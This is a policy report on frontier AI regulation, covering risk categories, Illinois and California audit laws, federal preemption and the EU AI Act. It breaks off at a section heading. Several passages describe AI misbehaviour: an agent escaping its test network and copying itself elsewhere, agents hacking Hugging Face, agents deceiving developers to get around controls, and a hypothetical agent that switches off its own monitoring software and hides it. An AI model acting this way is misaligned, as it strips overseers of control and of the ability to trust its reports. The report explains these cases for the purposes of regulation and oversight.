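# AI regulation, independent audits and US-China cooperation on frontier AI risk: the arguments and the obstacles

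## What is being asked for, and why

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, proposed laws and international agreements that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. AI regulation as a whole is broader and also covers uses such as hiring software, facial recognition and companion chatbots. Since 2023, a growing group of developers, researchers and commentators has called for binding safety rules for frontier companies, independent checks on the companies' claims, and an understanding between the United States and China about dangers both countries face. As of October 2026, the European Union and several American states have adopted rules, but the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments from the companies. Presidents Trump and Xi have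 agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks.

### Terms and degrees of rule

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the models that qualify change over time, most drafters of statutes use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers know this figure before training begins, when a model's exact abilities are still unknown. Compute is only a rough proxy for capability, though, because engineers keep learning to get the same capability from less of it, so a fixed threshold will in time miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. Some state laws also set a revenue threshold of $500 million a year to spare small firms. The legal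 scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds really free them from the burden.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give a model a hundred programs with known security holes and count how many it exploits. Such a test can show that a dangerous ability is present, but it is much worse at showing that one is absent, since the model may have failed only because the tester phrased the task badly or allowed too little time.

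An audit is an independent check of whether a company's safety claims are true and its safety practices are adequate. Auditors may run evaluations, but they also examine things that testing the model would not reveal, such as who can copy the model's files, whether staff followed the company's safety policy when a deadline was close, and whether managers passed on reports of incidents.

Proposals for binding rules differ mainly in how far they go. Suppose a company finishes a model that can break into banks' computer networks. Under a disclosure rule, the company must publish its safety policy and test results and report serious incidents, but it may then release the model. If an outside audit is also required, an auditor checks whether the published information is true and whether the company acted on its own results. Under mandatory testing, a qualified tester must examine the model for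 the dangers listed in the law, whether or not the company wanted to look for them. The company could still release the model after a bad result unless the government also has the power to block, which lets an agency forbid or reverse a release until the company has dealt with the danger.

### The four risks

Most current proposals aim to reduce some or all of four risks. The most immediate is cyberattack. A model could find an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use and write the code to exploit it, allowing a criminal who lacked the skill to do either to shut down a dozen hospitals for ransom. Another risk is biological weapons. A model could help a small group with little laboratory experience solve problems that would otherwise require an expert, allowing the group to grow and release a dangerous virus.

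Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) might break out of the closed network where its developers are testing it, copy itself to rented machines and continue working there. Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better ones, is dangerous mainly because it could make the other three dangers worse. If a company's models design their own successor in weeks instead of a year, new abilities in hacking or biology may arrive before anyone has thought to test for them.

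In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei calls for the law to cover these four areas. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he considers some of the risks better established than others. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model with a striking ability to attack software, has proven the cyber risk. He believes that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. The last two are forecasts by someone whose company sells the technology. There is also evidence of the cyber risk from outside Anthropic. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

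### The case for binding rules

The case is that developers know more about their models than anyone else does, that much of the harm would fall on other people, and that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone is careful.

Few people dispute that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. They hold the training data and the results of internal tests, and they often have weeks or months of experience with a model before the public sees it. They have little commercial reason to share any of this. Frazier, who is wary of most AI legislation, accepts that labs have no clear business interest in disclosing certain facts about their training practices that good policy probably depends on.

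But the same premise also supports an argument against regulation, since regulators who know less than the companies are likely to write bad rules. Amodei concedes this, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated tradeoffs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Drawing on Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, he adds that a company bound by a rigid list of requirements may spend nearly all its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks were never on the list. Such a list is much harder to change in law than in a company's own policy.

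Regulators' lack of knowledge is a good reason to begin with disclosure, as Anthropic did in 2025, and to give stricter rules an expiry date, as Frazier recommends. It is a weaker reason to oppose outside testing, because testing is one way regulators could get that knowledge.

A company that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, but the harm can fall on people who have no contract with it, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers have been disabled in an attack. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a common remedy is to let the victims sue. That works poorly for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so any damage beyond that point costs its owners nothing extra. The victims also might never be able to prove which model had helped the attacker. The argument is much weaker for everyday products. When a chatbot gives a shop's customers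 the wrong opening hours, the shop notices and finds another supplier. Frazier calls systems of limited ability "Boring AI" and would leave most of their uses unregulated, reserving intervention for frontier risks supported by solid evidence. That distinction is compatible with most of the proposals at issue, which apply only to the largest models.

Competition explains why the companies do not solve the problem themselves. Suppose two companies would each like to spend three more months on testing. If only one waits, it loses customers, investors and perhaps its best engineers, and the public is hardly safer, because the rival's model is on sale anyway. If neither waits, at least neither falls behind. Each therefore has reason to rush whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer that both wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds both companies removes the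 competitive disadvantage of waiting, which is why a developer might sincerely ask a government to regulate it.

A company might also ask for regulation out of self-interest. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favor established firms, and he reminds readers that Amodei has a good deal of money at stake. Many Americans share the suspicion. In a July 2026 survey by the polling firm Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of American adults thought that rules the industry drafts mainly serve the companies, and 9% thought that they mainly protect the public. Motives are hard to judge from outside, so it is more useful to look at whether a proposal exempts small firms and whether it gives an outsider real power over the company asking for it.

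### Why China comes in

The reasoning about competition applies to countries as well as companies. An American law can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the same standard, but it does not apply to a Chinese laboratory that trains and uses its models in China. A government that slows its own developers may therefore fear giving a rival the advantage, just as a careful company does. President Trump gives this reason for resisting a slowdown, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States.

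This fear is stronger between countries than between companies because the stakes are higher. Amodei compares a country with very powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. If officials on either side believe anything close to that, they will not give up a lead in exchange for a promise.

The United States and China can mostly get only promises from each other. No authority above them can inspect or fine them, as the US government can with two American companies. An agreement between them lasts only as long as each can check that the other is keeping it, or has its own reasons to keep it. Both do have such reasons, because neither an engineered virus nor an AI system that had escaped its operators would stop at a border. Each government therefore has an interest in the other's precautions, even when it has none in the other's success.

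People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Some think the United States should secure its lead first and bargain afterwards. Amodei leans this way. He wants the democracies to form a coalition, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and then draw in other countries by making membership attractive. Others would seek an agreement with China directly, since a race for the lead is itself one of the dangers. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters, in which 51% wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49% preferred that it act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting independently.

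The argument that regulation would set the US back in a race with China is stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a safety policy takes a company some staff time and is very unlikely to decide such a race. A power to hold back a finished model for months might matter a great deal. Opponents who cite China against all regulation therefore overstate the argument, but supporters of the strictest rules do need to answer it.

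### From a one-sentence warning to demands for binding law

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no rules, which made it easy to sign but left open the questions on which the signatories later disagreed.

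California's legislators took up some of those questions the following year with a bill known as SB 1047. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. No agency would have approved models in advance, so developers would have decided for themselves whether the risk was reasonable, though a court might have reviewed that decision later.

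The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous. The industry was divided, and some doubters did not oppose regulation itself. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill and says he had mixed feelings because he feared a law written so early would miss the risks that mattered.

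On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. They added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to that summer's budget bill, under which states that passed such laws would lose access to $500 million in federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors were among those who objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. By September, a Republican congressman had introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium, according to *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, published by the progressive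 outlet Common Dreams. California enacted the first state transparency law for frontier models that same month, and New York followed in December.

Some developers changed their position in 2026. Amodei had defended disclosure as the right policy while the risks were still indistinct. After Mythos Preview, he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that governments should treat frontier models like aircraft, with technical tests before release and the power to block a model that fails. The summer's security breaches, above all the attack on Hugging Face, made the demand for such regulation more urgent. By the end of September, Claims Journal reported, Amodei had promised to slow the development of the most advanced models. The Los Angeles Times described leaders of several frontier developers as calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

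### Public support

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults from a nationally representative online panel between June 16 and July 19, 2026, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. It asked whether "the government has done too little, too much, or about the right amount" in regulating AI, and 68% answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Democrats were more likely than Republicans to answer "too little", but 58% of Republicans also did. The overall figure was 65% in the spring, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

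The question mentions no particular rule or drawback, and a respondent who worries about children and chatbots gives the same answer as one who worries about engineered viruses. Later, narrower questions produced similar results. In late September, after the Hugging Face attack, 86% of the 1,202 adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. Verasight found that support fell only a little as the proposed rules grew stricter, from 89% for both compulsory disclosure of safety tests and independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment to 80% for federal authority to block a risky system.

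Opinion is less settled on who should write the rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should, and a third were not sure.

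## State laws that require audits: Illinois, California and New York

State legislators have written the only binding American rules on the safety of frontier models, though few people in Annenberg's survey would give the states the lead. On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315. California and New York already had transparency laws for large AI developers, but according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the first state to make those developers hire an independent auditor. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes on the bill as 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

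### What the Illinois Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Only large frontier developers need an auditor, and a developer counts as large if its corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

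The Act is about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a chain of hospitals, the attack seems to fall outside this definition, even if more than 50 patients die, because a human is overseeing the model.

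A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the risks of models it uses only internally. Each year the auditor checks whether the company has met these requirements, published the required report with each new model and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

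The Act does not set the thresholds or an acceptable level of risk, so a developer that promised little in its framework and kept those promises could pass. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and can recommend improvements. But the Act does not require the auditor to test a model, and nobody can block a release because of a bad report.

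An auditor counts as independent only if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". AI safety has no settled equivalent of the standards accountants use to audit company accounts, so the first auditors will have a good deal of freedom to choose their own.

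The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains why.

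Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version. This is a weakness, because the state could have to enforce the law using a document that the company has edited. The Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some full reports, perhaps through lawsuits.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur a penalty by skipping the audit, making a false statement, failing to report a serious incident or violating its own framework.

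### What the audit adds to the transparency laws

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the Illinois Act to California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the Illinois Act. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. They differ in details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is normally 15 days in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

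California's SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but compliance is hard to verify. The state's attorney general might learn of a breach from an employee's complaint or an accident, and otherwise has little to go on except what the company publishes about itself. Illinois requires an outside auditor to check whether the developer has complied. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a change from transparency to verification.

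In practice, an Illinois audit will probably examine how a company behaves everywhere, because a company that sells the same model in all fifty states is unlikely to write a separate safety policy for Illinois. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, though. Suppose AI agents broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but hurt no one and caused less than a billion dollars of damage. Illinois would require a report only if the agents had deceived their own developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, no report would be due if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

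### One company's year

A hypothetical privately held company earned $520 million in 2027 and finished a new model that December. The main training run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later training took another 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The company is therefore a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028.

From that day, the company must have a published framework and a disclosure statement on file with the emergency management agency, naming everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. It must also pay a share of the agency's costs. The requirement to retain an auditor begins 90 days later, on March 31. The first audit firm it approaches owns shares in the company and has to decline, so the company hires another for a fixed fee.

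Every three months the company sends the agency a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. In June it releases a second model. The company promised in its framework that outside biologists would test each model before release, but the biologists are running late and the managers release this one without their tests. The transparency report must summarize the company's risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

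In September an AI agent working on the company's own code switches off the software that monitors it and hides what it did. If the managers conclude that the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to report it. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority.

The auditor arrives in October and reads the release records. In the report, the auditor lists the missing biology test as a material deviation, gives the managers' reasons and recommends barring sales executives from waiving tests. The company receives the report on November 10 and has until December 10 to publish the summary and redacted copy. The attorney general can then sue over the broken promise for up to $1 million, or about 0.2% of the company's revenue. The second model has been on sale since June,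 and the penalty does not take it off the market. The company may have more to fear from the published report, because customers, insurers and the lawyers of anyone the model later harms can read it.

### California's licensed assessors

Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but does not license the auditors. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which both became law on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

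SB 813 began as an attempt to create what its supporters call a regulatory market. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such markets for AI in 2019. Under their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a ceiling on some risk, and licenses private firms to work out rules and tests to achieve them. Each developer must hire a licensed firm but can choose which one. The firms compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target, and the government withdraws the license of any firm whose clients miss it.

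Private firms can pay the salaries that AI engineers expect, and they can revise a test in weeks, while a legislature might need a year. But the government has to be able to tell good assessors from bad ones by their results. It can do this with elevator inspectors because elevators fail often enough to compare the inspectors' records. Catastrophes of the size that the Illinois Act describes are so rare that a careless assessor might have the same spotless record as a careful one for years, and attract more clients.

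The bill changed a great deal in the legislature, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the early version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell below their requirements. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

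By January 2026, California's SB 813 called for a new state commission to choose the assessors, now called independent verification organizations. Legislators later dropped the commission as well. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organization that promotes this kind of private oversight, as the source of the bill.

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much more modest. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organizations and procedures for suspending them. It has to consider their technical expertise, their conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. In a lawsuit, an audit under the agency's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, accurately presents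 the law as a voluntary framework, since it creates sellers for a regulatory market but requires no developer to use them. Buyers may come from Illinois, where developers will need auditors from January 2028, the month California's criteria are due.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct audits covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The law exempts licensed accountants from some requirements under certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. That should make it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the field.

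### When the company pays its own auditor

In both states, the audited company pays its auditor and can hire a different one next time. Finance has long used this arrangement, often with bad results. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

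Credit rating agencies had a similar problem. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could choose whichever agency gave the highest ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2008 crash.

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made lead partners leave an account after five years and created a public board to inspect audit firms. In its 2023 inspections, the board still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, although it picks riskier audits to review.

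An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence that payment rules matter. Factories there hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories then polluted less.

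The state laws adopt some of these remedies and leave out others.

| Weakness | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| The fee depends on the verdict | Prohibited | Prohibited for organizations designated under SB 813 |
| The auditor has other business with the client | No financial interest on either side; no express rule on consulting | AB 1405 bars financial, business and employment ties likely to impair independence |
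| The auditor hopes for a job with the client | No express rule | AB 1405 bars seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit |
| Nobody checks the auditor | No registry or inspections; the developer publishes a redacted report | Investigation after complaints, with possible removal from the registry |
| The client picks the auditor | Yes | Yes, among registered auditors from 2029 |

The ban on contingent fees addresses the most direct financial incentive to approve a client, but an auditor who receives the same fee whatever the verdict still wants the client to come back next year. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts without needing a bonus for doing so. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed it in the 12 months before. Neither rule appears in the summary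 of the signed law.

The largest omission is the choice of auditor, which was central to both the ratings failure and the Gujarat experiment. Illinois could change this without much new administration, because from January 2027 it will collect fees from large developers to pay for administering the Act, and it could pay state-assigned auditors the same way.

### Cost and the smaller companies

Start-ups and their allies complain that compliance costs weigh most on companies without a legal department. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a Washington panel on December 1 that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

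Supporters of the laws reply that the thresholds exempt small companies, which is largely true of the audit requirement. A start-up with $20 million in revenue does not need an auditor in Illinois, and very few start-ups will reach the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours. That would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour, though newer chips lower the cost.

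The exemption has gaps. A start-up that raises enough money to train a frontier model before it has much revenue must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A start-up that belongs to a technology giant counts as large because its revenue includes that of the whole group. It is also unclear how the rules apply to start-ups that fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The Illinois definition adds the compute of the original training run to that of the fine-tuning. Read literally, it might classify a company that spent a few thousand dollars adapting someone else's frontier model as a frontier developer, though the legislature probably did not intend this.

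Auditing firms can be small companies too. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees have to cover much of that cost, they will be a greater burden for a university spin-off with six researchers than for an accounting firm with thousands of employees.

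### The fight over preemption

Many technology companies would prefer Congress to replace the states' AI rules with one national law, which lawyers call preemption. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

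After the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium in July 2025, the Trump administration tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

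The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the dispute in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a broader AI law. The state replaced that law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled.

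Political pressure also stopped a bill in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a transparency law with the same thresholds as Illinois's. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back.

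The leading proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June. That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, said at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the three areas at the core of the Illinois Act.

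On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that changes this to "floor preemption". The federal rules would be a minimum, and states could keep any law that protects people more. This would fit easily with Illinois's Act, which already lets developers comply through a federal law that is at least as strict and also requires independent audits. Schruers would not get the single standard he wants, because companies would still have to track every state that exceeded the federal minimum. The outline also does not specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

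As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law preempting the states' frontier AI rules, and the full text of Trahan's revision is not public. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A broad ban on state rules is therefore unlikely to pass. But 56 senators are too few to end a filibuster, and any federal floor would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its first audits are still due from 2028.

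## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but no official there can stop a release. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them for large-scale dangers and reduce any they find. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to order a model off the European market. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Companies don't need permission to release a model, so they make their own assessment, which the Commission can later overrule.

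### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act has rules for all "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU applies stricter duties to models with "systemic risk". This roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities and can spread through the many products built on one model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such abilities once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Illinois, California and New York, so a developer would reach it after spending roughly $14 million on computing instead of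 $140 million. The EU also has no revenue threshold, so its rules reach much smaller companies.

Under Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the developer can then contest the presumption by trying to show, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. That power partly answers Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but only if someone identifies dangerous small models in time.

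### The duties and the Code of Practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on the website of a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, contains four main duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
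- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models; and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's examples of risks that developers must address include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Automated AI research isn't among the examples. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a developer that gives its model away under an open license has the same duties as one that sells access.

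Article 55 leaves many details open, such as how much testing is enough. The Commission asked independent experts to fill them in, and they published the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns models with systemic risk. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, which Article 55 requires "without undue delay". A developer has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

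A company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing doesn't guarantee that the Commission will agree. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus, confirms that such codes create no presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another adequate way of meeting them.

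### When outsiders must test the model

Under the safety chapter, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. The signatory is exempt if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The evaluators must get adequate access to the model, which can include the numerical activity inside it, its written chain of reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. Access to that version is especially important for biology, because a model trained to refuse questions about viruses will fail a virology test whether or not it could otherwise answer them. Testing a version without the refusals shows what someone could get from the model by bypassing them, or by stealing the model and removing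 them.

Exempting comparably safe models makes sense when a company releases a slightly smaller version of a model that outsiders have just tested. But developers might stretch the comparison. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores might differ in an ability that the benchmarks don't measure. The exemption for companies that fail to find evaluators is harder to defend. Few organizations can do this work, so a company that starts looking a month before release may well find them all busy. The company also chooses its evaluators, as in Illinois.

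Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese reporters in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 of the Act, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing, doesn't mention outside experts. They appear only in the voluntary Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own staff's tests are good enough, and a court might eventually have to decide.

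### Who signed

Arab 48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Google signed with reservations, warning that the Act and the Code might slow the development and use of AI in Europe. No large Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission page quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. The company said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The charge that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't expressly require what the Code requires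 on outside evaluators. But this is a weaker reason to reject the whole safety chapter, because most of it explains how to carry out duties that Meta has anyway.

### What changed in August 2026

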